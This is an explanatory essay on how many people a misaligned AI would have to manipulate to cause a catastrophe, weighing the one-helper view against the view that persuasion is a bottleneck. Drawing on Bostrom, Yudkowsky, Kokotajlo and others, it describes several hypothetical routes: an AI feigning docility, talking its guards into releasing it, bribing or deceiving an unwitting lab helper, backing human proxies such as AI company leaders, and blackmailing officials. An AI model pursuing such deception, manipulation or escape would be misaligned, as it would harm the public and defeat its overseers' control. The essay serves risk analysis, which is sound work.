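# How many people would a misaligned AI have to manipulate to cause a catastrophe?

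## The question and the distinctions it needs

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have to explain how an AI with harmful goals could cause harm in the physical world. In most of the routes they describe, someone builds a device, signs a form, ships a parcel or fails to raise an alarm. They disagree about how many people the AI would have to manipulate, with answers ranging from none to most of a country.

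The disagreement over how many people a misaligned AI would have to manipulate belongs to the study of threat models. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) uses this term for systematic assessments of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Bales notes that a threat model can be conditional, meaning that its author may assume certain things about the future and work out what would follow. In the same way, those who discuss this question assume an AI with a harmful goal, which may never exist, and try to work out how much human help it would still need.

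### Why people enter the story

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, produces text. When connected to other programs, it can also move files, messages and money, but it cannot do physical work such as carrying a crate upstairs. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this limit to fine motor control, which engineers have found extremely hard to reproduce in machines. According to the essay, many writers on AI takeover (AI seizing control from humanity) therefore assume that the AI would recruit people for the physical work. That assumption will become less accurate as robots improve, because an AI would need fewer people.

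Institutions create a separate need for people. A bank may require a second employee to approve a large transfer, a pharmacist has to release certain drugs in person, and an officer confirms an order to fire. Software could easily carry out many of these acts, but the rules exist to prevent that. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, uses "human in the loop" for arrangements in which people review and approve an automated system's actions before it executes them. This need would remain even with better robots, and it disappears only where an institution lets software give the approval or the AI finds a way around the rule.

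An AI could choose from many more people when it needs physical labor, which almost anyone can provide, than when it needs a signature that only the holder of a particular office can give.

### Misaligned AI, catastrophe, persuasion, manipulation

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment a little more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which an AI does what a malicious user intends, such as writing fraudulent letters for a criminal. Holden Karnofsky complains in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that many people instinctively picture misuse when they hear of dangerous AI and find the idea of an AI acting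 on its own comical. Evidence about misuse is still relevant here, because a manipulative message should work about as well whether a criminal requested it or the AI wrote it on its own.

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control over society. Bales uses the philosopher Toby Ord's narrower notion of existential catastrophe. This is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as in extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopian dictatorship. A plague that killed a hundred million people and then ended would count under the wider definition but probably not under Ord's. The choice of definition may affect the answer, because holding power over a society for decades probably takes more human cooperation than a single act of destruction.

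Persuasion is changing what a person believes or does through communication, honest or not. The definition includes behaviour because a harmful plan depends on what people do, and people often hold an opinion for years without acting on it. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) likewise count influence on both belief and behaviour. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, confine AI persuasion to changes of belief, but they do not require, as most people would, that somebody intends the change. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking in 2022 whether the company's language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine came to think that the model was sentient, although Google had not intended it to convince him of anything. His supervisor dismissed the idea and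 put him on leave, and he took it to the public.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Akbulut and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator avoids that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Bengio and colleagues instead emphasize the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, and warn that researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence in practice. Part of that disagreement is ethical and doesn't need to be settled here. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, but what matters for a catastrophe is what the person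 then does, and honest persuasion can lead someone to do as much damage as a lie can.

### Ways to get a person to act

Talk of manipulation can hide how many other means there are. 80,000 Hours' *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, an article from a careers advice organisation, lists paying people, promising them wealth, power or happiness, persuading them (by deception, or by appeals to morality or ideology) and coercing them. Burtell and Woodside's work on chatbots adds emotional attachment. All of these have familiar counterparts in ordinary life:

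- **Honest argument:** a doctor shows a patient her test results, and she gives up smoking.
- **Deception:** a caller pretends to be from the bank, and the customer reads out his password.
- **Payment:** a shop pays a courier to take a box across town.
- **Promises:** a manager holds out a promotion next year, and an employee works through the weekend.
- **Threats:** a landlord mentions eviction, and the tenant finds the rent.
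- **Emotional attachment:** a woman lends her brother money that she would refuse to a stranger.

Deception is manipulation by definition, and so is a promise made with no intention of keeping it. Cultivating or exploiting someone's attachment is manipulation when it serves a hidden purpose. Akbulut and colleagues do not count threats as manipulation, because coercion forcibly narrows a person's options without interfering with their reasoning. Fair payment for an accurately described job is not manipulation on any of these definitions. An AI could combine several means on the same person. Bengio and colleagues mention that AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, could order presents for their targets or blackmail them.

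Many people have already grown fond of a chatbot, though attachment is the entry on the list that readers are most likely to doubt. Burtell and Woodside report that Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot originally created by Microsoft, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. According to an in-house study, its conversations averaged 23 turns a session, compared with nine for text messages between humans. One user of a similar product, Replika, described it to researchers as a "wife kind of thing". This doesn't show that users would do something dangerous because a chatbot asked, but Burtell and Woodside worry that whoever controls such a program could use that trust.

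### Approached, compliant, required

"How many people would it take?" can refer to the number of people the AI approaches, the number who comply (do what it asks), or the number who must comply for the plan to work.

Suppose a plan requires one person, anywhere in the world, to rent a computer server in their own name. The AI writes to a million people to ask for this, and fifty comply (the figures are invented). Only one in 20,000 people complied, but that is still fifty times as many helpers as the plan requires. The objection that no AI could persuade a million people therefore confuses the number approached with the number required.

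Approaching so many people is easier for an AI than for a human recruiter. Burtell and Woodside point out that an AI could address millions directly and at once, whereas a human movement has to persuade some people who then persuade others. But Bengio and colleagues note that getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it, and anyone who declines might report the approach.

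Other plans need different success rates. If only the head of a particular laboratory can authorise an experiment, the AI has to persuade that one person, and a success rate of one in 20,000 is useless to it. If the plan is to win a national election, the AI needs millions of people and has to persuade a large share of everyone it reaches. So even an exact measure of how often an AI persuades people cannot establish how dangerous it is without knowing how many people the plan requires and whether they are interchangeable.

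Writers on both sides conflate these cases. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* casts doubt on an AI's ability to manipulate "large groups of humans", but one of the passages it quotes in that discussion describes an AI that bribes or persuades a single person. The passage is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for predicting that advanced AI will kill everyone. Doubts about manipulating large groups do not apply to his scenario, which depends on whether one person's act could cause a catastrophe.

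### Who counts as a helper

Any of three people might rent the server in the example above. One knows that a misaligned AI will run on it and expects a reward when the AI comes to power. Another believes that it will host research for a medical charity. The third is a freelancer who sets up servers for clients and has never asked what they are for. All three would do the same thing, but the AI depends on each of them in a different way.

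A knowing ally is useful because he or she can improvise, keep secrets and lie to the police, but also knows enough to betray the plan. In passages quoted in *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, Karnofsky imagines AIs sincerely offering such allies better treatment under future AI rule. The charity's supporter helps only while he or she believes the story, which a telephone call to the charity might disprove. The freelancer has no story to check, but might stop if he isn't paid or if the job is odd enough to make him curious.

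The charity's supporter and the freelancer are both unwitting helpers, people who do part of a harmful plan without knowing its purpose. A helper may also not know that the client is an AI, as in Yudkowsky's example. But a freelancer may know that a program hired him, see nothing strange in that, and still not know the plan's purpose. The broader term "human proxy" covers anyone through whom an AI exercises power, whether or not that person knows it.

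The freelancer's case makes the question hard to answer as worded. If the AI told him nothing false and paid the going rate, it probably did not manipulate him. An AI might use the labour of a hundred such people without, strictly speaking, manipulating any of them. For judging the danger, it is more useful to count the people whose cooperation the plan requires, however the AI obtains it.

### Four positions, and two meanings of "bottleneck"

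One view is that manipulating a single person, or a handful, would be enough, because one act by someone who doesn't understand what they are doing could start the harm. A second view is that large-scale harm takes so much human cooperation that an AI dependent on persuasion would fail. A third is that AI will sway millions of people because they will rely on it for information and advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* applies this worry to government, with the example of an AI that turns an official against a trusted adviser. The last view is that catastrophe needs little or no persuasion, since an AI might gain power by hacking, inventing new technology or fighting. Karnofsky stresses that by "defeat" he means literal defeat, not subtle manipulation.

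People use the bottleneck claim to make two separate arguments. One is that persuasion is too weak to get the cooperation that the plan requires. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* makes this argument, expressing doubt that an AI communicating by text or video could inspire the loyalty that Napoleon did. Bengio and colleagues give more general reasons for caution, namely that outside the laboratory people face worse consequences for being wrong and hear competing voices.

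The other argument is that even if people did what the AI asked, their help would not be enough, because causing the harm also takes specialised equipment, raw materials, long testing and know-how that comes only with practice. The same essay argues on these grounds that strangers hired online could not build advanced weapons in a few months, however intelligent the AI directing them.

Evidence against one argument may not weaken the other. For example, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that adults are hard to convert but points to people with "AI psychosis", who it claims already act in the interests of chatbot personas and against their own earlier habits. If that description is right, it counts against the claim that persuasion is too weak, but it is irrelevant to whether those people could build a weapon.

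## The view that one person, or a few, would be enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI that is far more capable than people in nearly every field and wants to seize power in a world where it has no equal. The book's sixth chapter, *Cognitive Superpowers*, lists six "superpowers" that would help it: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

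Bostrom divides the takeover into four phases. In the first, human programmers do most of the work of improving the AI, and in the second, the AI is better at this than they are. In the third, it prepares in secret, perhaps while pretending to be docile, and in the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly. People matter most in the third phase. If the developers have confined the AI to an isolated computer, it might talk its guards into connecting it to the internet. In role-plays called AI-box experiments, a person playing a confined AI has sometimes talked another player, acting as its guard, into letting it out. This is weak evidence about a real AI because the guard knew the "AI" was human.

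Once online, the AI could persuade human collaborators "to serve as its legs and hands", hack into robots and automated laboratories, or earn money and pay for what it needs. Bostrom thinks that "a single pair of helping human hands, those of a pliable accomplice", would probably be enough to complete the secret preparation. After that, the AI would build its own machinery and need nobody. His estimate of one person covers only the period from the AI's arrival on the internet until it can make things for itself, so an AI that started in confinement might have to win over a guard as well.

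### One laboratory step

Bostrom takes his main example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2022) retells it in *AGI Ruin* as one of the reasons he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) to kill everyone. The AI gets access to the internet, designs biological molecules and orders them from a commercial supplier. It then "bribes/persuades some human who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to carry out one simple laboratory step. This produces a microscopic factory that can build better ones, and eventually the AI has tiny machines all over the world that kill everyone at once.

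The human helper does a little manual work, and the AI supplies all the ingenuity. Bostrom points out that people talk gullible internet users into following simple instructions every day, and he thinks only the engineering requires greater-than-human intelligence. The scenario therefore does not depend on superhuman persuasion, meaning persuasion clearly more effective than that of the best human persuaders. A competent swindler could recruit the helper, and, as with the rented server, a low success rate would be enough.

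"One person" is a slightly misleading count, though, because the supplier's employees and the courier are unwitting helpers too. The AI doesn't have to recruit them, since they are doing their normal jobs, but the plan fails if one of them becomes suspicious and stops the order. Yudkowsky means that only one person has to do something out of the ordinary.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement to the book, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, is more cautious about the number and suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. To show that such an AI could get outside help, Yudkowsky and Soares cite crime bosses who ran their empires from prison and several existing AI systems. Language models planned a storytelling event and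 invited people to it. Another unintentionally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, a model that often flattered its users, many of them demanded it back.

These examples support less than they seem to. The people who turned up for the parade expected an evening out, and the ChatGPT users were asking for a product they liked. Nobody took a risk for an AI or handled anything dangerous. But the laboratory scenario only requires somebody to do a small job because they believe a plausible story, and a crowd waiting for an imaginary parade is some evidence that people will do that. The comparison with crime bosses is weaker, because a boss in prison usually has an organisation outside that already fears or trusts him, while a newly escaped AI would have to start with strangers and money.

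### The argument in five steps

Without the details, which Bostrom himself calls unknowable, the argument runs like this:

1. Some single acts have enormous consequences.
2. Some people are in a position to perform such an act.
3. The AI can choose whom to approach.
4. The person need not know what the act is for.
5. One success is enough.

Ordinary fraud supports steps three and four. Fraudsters choose their targets, and a deceived clerk can approve a payment without knowing where the money is going. An AI could pass over thousands of cautious people and choose someone who is careless, in debt or obliging. That person could have normal morals, so the AI would not have to find the rare person who wants a catastrophe. An unwitting helper can't betray the plan, but he also can't correct mistakes in it. He won't know if the liquid in a flask has turned the wrong colour, for example, so the AI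 has to foresee every difficulty or find a way to watch him work.

Step five assumes that failed attempts do the AI little harm. But if one of the people it approaches calls the police, it may never get another attempt, so its odds of success depend on how likely a failure is to stop it as well as on how many people it can reach. Yudkowsky argues that people have to get AI right on the "first critical try", because once a dangerously capable AI has killed everyone there is no second attempt. He is surely right that humanity could not learn from such a mistake, but that doesn't mean the AI could learn from all of its own. If its developers caught it recruiting a laboratory assistant, they might cut off its internet connection the same day.

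The argument depends mostly on its first step, that there is a critical act, which one person or a small group performs and without which the harmful plan fails. In this case, the act is also enough for the plan to succeed. An act can have such large consequences for two reasons. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the act is trivial and matters only because of what the AI has designed. Many people could perform it, so recruiting is easy, but the AI must first solve an engineering problem that nobody has come close to solving. An act can also matter because of the office a person holds, as with an officer who can order a missile launch. The AI then doesn't have to invent anything, but it must recruit one of a handful of people, who are usually subject to institutional checks.

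In every example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the AI needs new technology or a difficult target. Their single helper is easy to find because they assume that the AI has already developed the technology.

One practical doubt is whether a lone laboratory worker could achieve so much, however good the AI's instructions were. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a more general doubt in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. He denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their command over nature. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He asks what would follow if a superintelligence were to people as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a man is to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains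 than mice but almost no control over them.

Yudkowsky has an answer to a narrower version of this doubt. Critics used to ask him how even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem (roughly, working out what shape a protein will take). He hears the question less often since DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts those shapes. This is a fair point against anyone who declares a scientific problem out of reach for AI. But predicting a protein's shape is far short of designing molecules that assemble themselves into a factory, and we can infer little from one solved problem about how many remain.

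Bostrom and Yudkowsky both present the laboratory story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. They argue that it would probably think of something better than any human can, so a flaw in this plan should not reassure anyone. That reasoning is sound if the plan would work. Otherwise the plan sets no lower bound, and the argument rests on the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent system will find some way to turn a small amount of human help into overwhelming power. Davis disputes this claim, and no example of an AI plan that might have worked can settle it.

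### Backing several ambitious people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on exotic technology. The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who thought that society notices new routes to power and resists them. It replies that individual people have taken over whole countries, so an AI should be able to do the same by choosing "a portfolio of human proxies" and helping them. According to the essay, a superintelligence would probably have much faster routes, but this one must exist because humans have already taken it.

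A dictator would be useful to a misaligned AI because dictators can get things built. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI manipulating such a ruler could have factories and robots built until it no longer needed people. The ruler would also find it easier to control subordinates than Stalin did, because AI makes much more thorough surveillance possible.

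A sceptic might object that dictators were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and nobody can plan to be in the right country at the right moment. The essay gives three replies. First, an AI can wait too, and it may not have to wait long, because AI itself will probably cause upheaval, for instance through unemployment. Second, Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Such conscious scheming is rare in general but much less rare among dictators, which suggests that it helps (although, according to a footnote, Bonaparte was more of an opportunist). Third, if luck does matter, the AI can back many ambitious people at the start and put more effort into the ones who make progress.

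The second reply shows that scheming improves a person's chances, but not that those chances are good. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten thousand people who scheme for control of a country ever gets it, compared with one in ten million of everyone else. Scheming then makes success a thousand times more likely, but an AI that backed a hundred schemers would still have only about a one per cent chance that any of them succeeded. To reach an even chance, its help would have to improve each schemer's prospects roughly seventyfold. Perhaps a superintelligence could do that, but we can't tell from the historical record of unaided humans.

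The sum also assumes that the proxies succeed or fail independently, which is probably false. A politician the AI had abandoned might talk about the strange adviser who stopped answering his messages, and one credible story like that would put all the other proxies under suspicion. A proxy who wins is also a problem, because he needs the AI less once he controls an army and may prefer to rule for himself.

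The essay also describes a quicker version, in which the AI starts with the leaders of AI companies. According to the essay, they are the most obvious targets and unusually easy to persuade, because people who expect AI to turn out well are more likely to end up in those jobs, and because people tend to favour what they helped to create. The AI would also gain enormously from persuading them. AI models write code that runs almost everywhere, so a company under an AI's influence could distribute spyware in it. The company could also reach almost a billion people through its chatbot, and the AI could look for further proxies among them.

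This is the essay's most worrying suggestion, but there is little evidence for it. It is believable that company leaders are biased in favour of their own products, but the idea that one of them could become a proxy for an AI is a guess about character. These people also know more than most about how AI systems deceive. A chief executive who wanted spyware in the company's software would also need engineers to insert it or fail to notice it, unless the engineers had already handed both the writing and the checking of code to the AI.

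The essay's title describes the persuasiveness required as "slightly super", and some readers doubted that even this was near. One commenter argued that superhuman mathematics should arrive well before superhuman persuasion, because evolution has been improving human persuasion for a very long time but never selected people for mathematics. There is now some evidence on the other side. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than human experts did, in text conversations about policy and charitable donations. However, getting someone to give more to charity is much easier than turning a company leader into the AI's proxy.

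Another commenter suggested a version in which the AI need not be very clever, only likeable enough that several talented people become attached to it. Because they all trusted it, they could cooperate with one another, and the commenter guessed that five people of slightly above average ability with different skills would already be formidable. They might win a politician's favor for the AI or discredit its opponents, perhaps without being asked. But the commenter thought the most useful recruits would be young professionals such as engineers and security experts, who seemed surprisingly resistant to falling for a chatbot. This is one person's impression of people online, but any plan that relies on attachment could have the same problem, because the people easiest to win over may not be the ones it needs.

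A third commenter asked what an AI would do with its power if it still couldn't run the world without people. The reply was that it would convince everyone that its goals were safe, speed up the development of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. In this scenario, a few proxies are enough at first, but they would have to keep the secret, or stay deceived themselves, until the robots were built.

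### Pizarro and the Inca

People who think a few people would be enough often cite historical cases, especially the Spanish conquest of Peru. Kokotajlo (2020), who warns that he is not a historian, describes it in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. The emperor let him approach because Pizarro promised that he came in peace. When they met, Pizarro's men ambushed the emperor's attendants and took the emperor hostage, and the imperial forces nearby backed away. For some months the Spaniards gave orders through their captive. Then they killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco.

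Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, with technology and cunning that are better than its opponents' but not enormously better. If the same is true of AI, a takeover would need neither godlike inventions nor unlimited powers of persuasion. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without, in which the side with advisers wins and then discovers that the advisers are in charge.

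Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor resembles the argument in five steps. He picked one person, deceived him about the purpose of a meeting, and gained control over a chain of command built to obey him. But Pizarro had imprisoned the emperor, not won him over, and controlling him was only the beginning. When Pizarro arrived, the Inca were in the middle of a civil war and a devastating plague. He needed local allies to take Cuzco, and the Spaniards went on governing through puppet rulers. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and raised a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not gain complete control until 1572, forty years after the ambush.

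Readers made the point about disease to Kokotajlo at the time. He added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but later withdrew it after reading three long history books. His third case was one good reason to withdraw it. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without the help of plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted only strategic ports, a much smaller aim than ruling an empire. He too depended on local allies, whom Kokotajlo calls crucial to his success.

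Allies were even more important in Mexico, which Hernán Cortés had invaded with about 500 men in 1519. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés commanded about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, so at least 98% of the winning side was not Spanish. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo puts alliances at the centre of his explanation, describing military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. Asked about failures, he estimated that between six and twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and said that Pizarro and Cortés had nearly met the same end.

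The conquests are therefore good evidence that a few people can start a takeover, but not that they can finish one alone. The Spaniards had to persuade only a small number of leaders, who brought tens of thousands of followers with them. An AI with well-placed proxies might use existing loyalties in the same way, so that it manipulated only a few people even though very many had to cooperate. Many of Cortés's allies resented Aztec rule and so had their own reasons to fight. They knew they were siding with the Spaniards, but not that the Spaniards would later break the treaties and rule them as well.

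## The view that persuasion is a bottleneck

Cortés could not have taken the Aztec capital without local allies, and an AI with no body would depend on people even more than he did. Some critics of takeover scenarios think this dependence would defeat it. Their bottleneck argument combines points that different people make separately:

1. An AI without hands has to get people to do its physical work.
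2. Causing a catastrophe takes many people and a long time.
3. People resist requests that go against their interests.
4. Institutions notice an attempt to gain power on that scale, and they push back.

If these claims are true, the AI has to keep persuading people who have good reason to refuse, while others try to stop it. The claims can hold despite a few exceptions. Some people will do almost anything for money or love, but a few such people are little use to an AI that needs thousands. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept the first claim but deny the second.

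### Could an AI lead large numbers of people?

The 2022 critique of takeover scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum responds to articles by Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also researches and writes about AI risk. The critic complains that all three skip practical questions, including how an AI would manipulate large groups. Karnofsky, for instance, imagines human allies renting servers and buying property for an AI headquarters, which the authorities would struggle to spot because it would legally belong to a person. He also suggests AIs could threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs.

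The critic replies that people have usually gained great power differently, by winning large numbers of followers who carried out their orders. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler did this through personal presence, oratory and a record of success. An AI that communicates by text or video has no obvious way to inspire the same loyalty. It could use bribes and threats instead, but the critic thinks successful leaders did not mainly rely on those. This is debatable for Genghis Khan, who used terror extensively, though more against his enemies than to win followers.

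An AI that relied on money would be vulnerable because governments can freeze accounts and obstruct transfers. An AI that controlled territory would not depend on a bank, but other countries could blockade or sanction it. The critic points to Vladimir Putin, who has far more power than a new AI could easily acquire but still struggles to impose his will on his own population and his neighbours.

A human "front man" could supply the missing presence, but the followers would then be loyal to him, and the AI would depend on him to keep them. In the comments below the critique, Kokotajlo replied that history has many examples of people who ruled from behind the throne without any title, because the officials were loyal to them. Such rulers sometimes lose everything when the officials stop listening, he wrote, but this doesn't always happen. He accepts that the AI would be taking a risk, but he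 doesn't accept that the risk rules the plan out.

Kokotajlo also thinks that a charismatic AI could lead openly, with followers like Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient. He asks whether the critic found it implausible that people in the film *Her* form personal relationships with an AI. Such relationships no longer seem far-fetched, since millions of people now use companion chatbots. But Lemoine went public, so he is a poor example of someone who would help an AI in secret.

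The critic also questions where the AI would get its social skills. People learn them over years of dealing with others, and plenty of intelligent, wealthy adults never learn them well. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for success, seems poorly suited to teaching it how to manage a large organisation. The critic objects to writers who simply define an AGI as having this ability and then base a takeover story on it.

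Kokotajlo replies that future AIs will have read the whole internet and chatted with millions of people during training. He adds that a system that is good at generalising to new tasks might well generalise to manipulation, and that one that is bad at it perhaps should not count as an AGI. The last point doesn't help him much, because the critic was already complaining about definitions. Kokotajlo's view does have empirical support on conversation, since AI systems outdid expert human persuaders in the experiments that Clark reported in June 2026. But running an organisation of thousands for several years is a different skill, and success in short conversations is only weak evidence of it.

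### The limits of words

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that even an extremely intelligent AI could do much by talking. He is confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself", because words do not work that way. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But he expects AI to serve its makers, as domesticated animals do, and in a remark quoted on Econlib he called stories of AI turning on mankind "just paranoid".

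Caplan's example combines one of the hardest requests imaginable with almost no time to make it. Most takeover scenarios involve easier requests and longer conversations. Someone who couldn't be driven to suicide by any ten words might still fall for an ordinary phone scam.

A post on the forum LessWrong starts from Caplan's remark and sets out a scale of persuasive power, so people can say where they think the limit is. Its author wrote it in a day and presents it as an invitation to debate.

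| Level | What the AI could get people to do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Accept a well-supported explanation, but less than a good salesman could achieve | People know they are talking to a machine and can close the laptop |
| Ordinary human | As much as a friend who really wants something, or the best local car salesman | The AI has little to offer in return |
| Charismatic leader | Devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen | Such leaders owed much to circumstances and publicity |
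| Charismatic leader to very many people at once | The same, with a message fitted to each person | Fitting messages to individuals may add little |
| Hypnotic | Some things they would never normally do | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
| Complete control | Anything their bodies are capable of | Brains may be too chaotic to steer, and conversation may carry too little information |

The author thinks AI has already passed the lowest level and would be surprised if it got beyond the fourth, the charismatic leader who can speak to a great many people at once. One reason is that intelligence cannot always make up for a lack of means. A chess program far better than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. An AI that can only talk has a similar handicap.

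*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) supports part of this. It treats the computation a brain or machine needs to find a persuasive message as a main constraint on persuasion. An AI with a great deal of computing power can do more of this computation than a person can. But predicting one person's brain well enough to control it might take more computation than any machine could manage, which is one reason to doubt that an AI could reach the top of the scale.

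Much ordinary persuasion also involves an exchange. An employer offers a salary and a friend offers company, but a chatbot can offer neither by default. Even attention is worth less when it comes from a machine. When Lyndon Johnson led the US Senate, he had limited time and could not help or threaten every senator, so a senator he badgered knew that the vote mattered and that Johnson would remember a refusal. If an AI can badger everyone at once, its badgering signals neither of these things.

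An AI could acquire things to exchange, however. It might earn money, or give advice so good that people have an interest in keeping it happy. One LessWrong reader believed for a year and a half that "super persuasion" made no sense except as hypnosis and drugs, until a friend pointed out that people who use the term usually include bribery, blackmail and deception. The reader had been thinking only of talk. Caplan's remark is also only about what words can do by themselves, and people do many things for money that they could not be talked into.

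The scale's author also doubts that charisma that works on some people will work on others. Rasputin gained great influence over the Russian Tsar and Tsarina, but they were unusually vulnerable because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and the Tsarina was foreign-born and isolated. Society pushed back when stronger-willed people saw what was happening and murdered him. Yet Rasputin had become powerful by winning over two people, so his career also fits the view that an AI would need only a few people if they were the right ones.

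### Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski (2016), a web developer, made a similar point about the limits of intelligence in a talk called *The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking was far more intelligent than the cat and knew a lot about cats, but he could not persuade it to go in if it didn't want to. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was disabled, because he thought an AI would also begin without a working body and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. He added that even Einstein, whom he described as burly, would struggle to get an unwilling cat into a carrier.

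*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published in 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that an internet connection is enough. Software can trade shares, send email, make telephone calls, rent computers and hire freelancers. If an AI needed a cat in a carrier, it could hire somebody on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. MIRI adds that humans are easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail through a text channel, because they cooperate far more and often act on abstract ideas and long chains of reasoning.

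Cegłowski's deeper worry was that a mind far more intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. Today's language models make this less convincing because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and we have no comparable record of how cats think.

MIRI is right that an AI could get errands done, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks a program without a body is helpless. But the TaskRabbit example hardly affects the bottleneck argument, which makes a weaker claim. Hiring one person to catch a cat is easy because the job is harmless and takes an hour. A critic can accept that and still doubt that the AI could get thousands of people to work for years on something that would ruin them.

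### Why people are hard to fool

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail when they go against what the audience already believes or wants. He reasons that if our ancestors had believed whatever anyone told them, others would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and people would have stopped listening. Since we still rely on what others tell us, we must have evolved ways of checking it. Mercier thinks that people compare a message with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and whose interests the message serves.

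These checks evolved for dealing with other humans, so an AI might get past some of them. It could pose as a colleague, or earn a reputation for competence by being right about thousands of small things. But the checks need not be sophisticated to work. Cegłowski calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person". When he lived in Vermont, he listened to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. His remedy is to consider who is talking. If people in strange robes come to his door, their robes and remote compound are good reasons not to join them, even if he can't refute their argument that a UFO is coming.

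Cegłowski takes this idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed as a young man that he found every eccentric history of the world convincing until he read the next one. The histories contradicted each other, so he decided to stop trusting his own sense of being convinced. Cegłowski uses the idea against people who worry about superintelligence, but it would also protect someone against a superintelligence, because the AI could win every argument with him and still not get him to do what it wanted.

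Religions show how hard it is to convert adults on a large scale. The essay that proposed working through several human proxies attributes most religious growth to high birth rates and conquest, because adults already hold competing beliefs. It still predicts that an AI would do better than human preachers, since people would be easier to convert to "a god that actually responds to prayers". If that failed, the AI could start with children, as religions have done, but this would take many years and give parents and teachers time to notice.

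### The efficient market for power

In an efficient financial market, easy profits disappear quickly because traders compete for them. The friend whose debate led to the essay on human proxies thinks power works much the same way. If someone finds a new method of gaining influence, rivals copy it or block it. He contrasts societies with software. A hacker can suddenly take control of a computer that was running normally, but people adapt to new tricks, and even to strange events they can't explain.

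Large organisations also contain people who can object. A reader of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* raised this point against a comparison between AI and corporations. The reader argued that employees' interests conflict more as a company grows, that employees can usually stop it from doing anything too objectionable, and that big corporate conspiracies tend to leak. The reader thought an AI would avoid this problem because it can coordinate with itself. Copies of an AI might keep a secret better than employees do, but any people they brought into the plan could still leak it.

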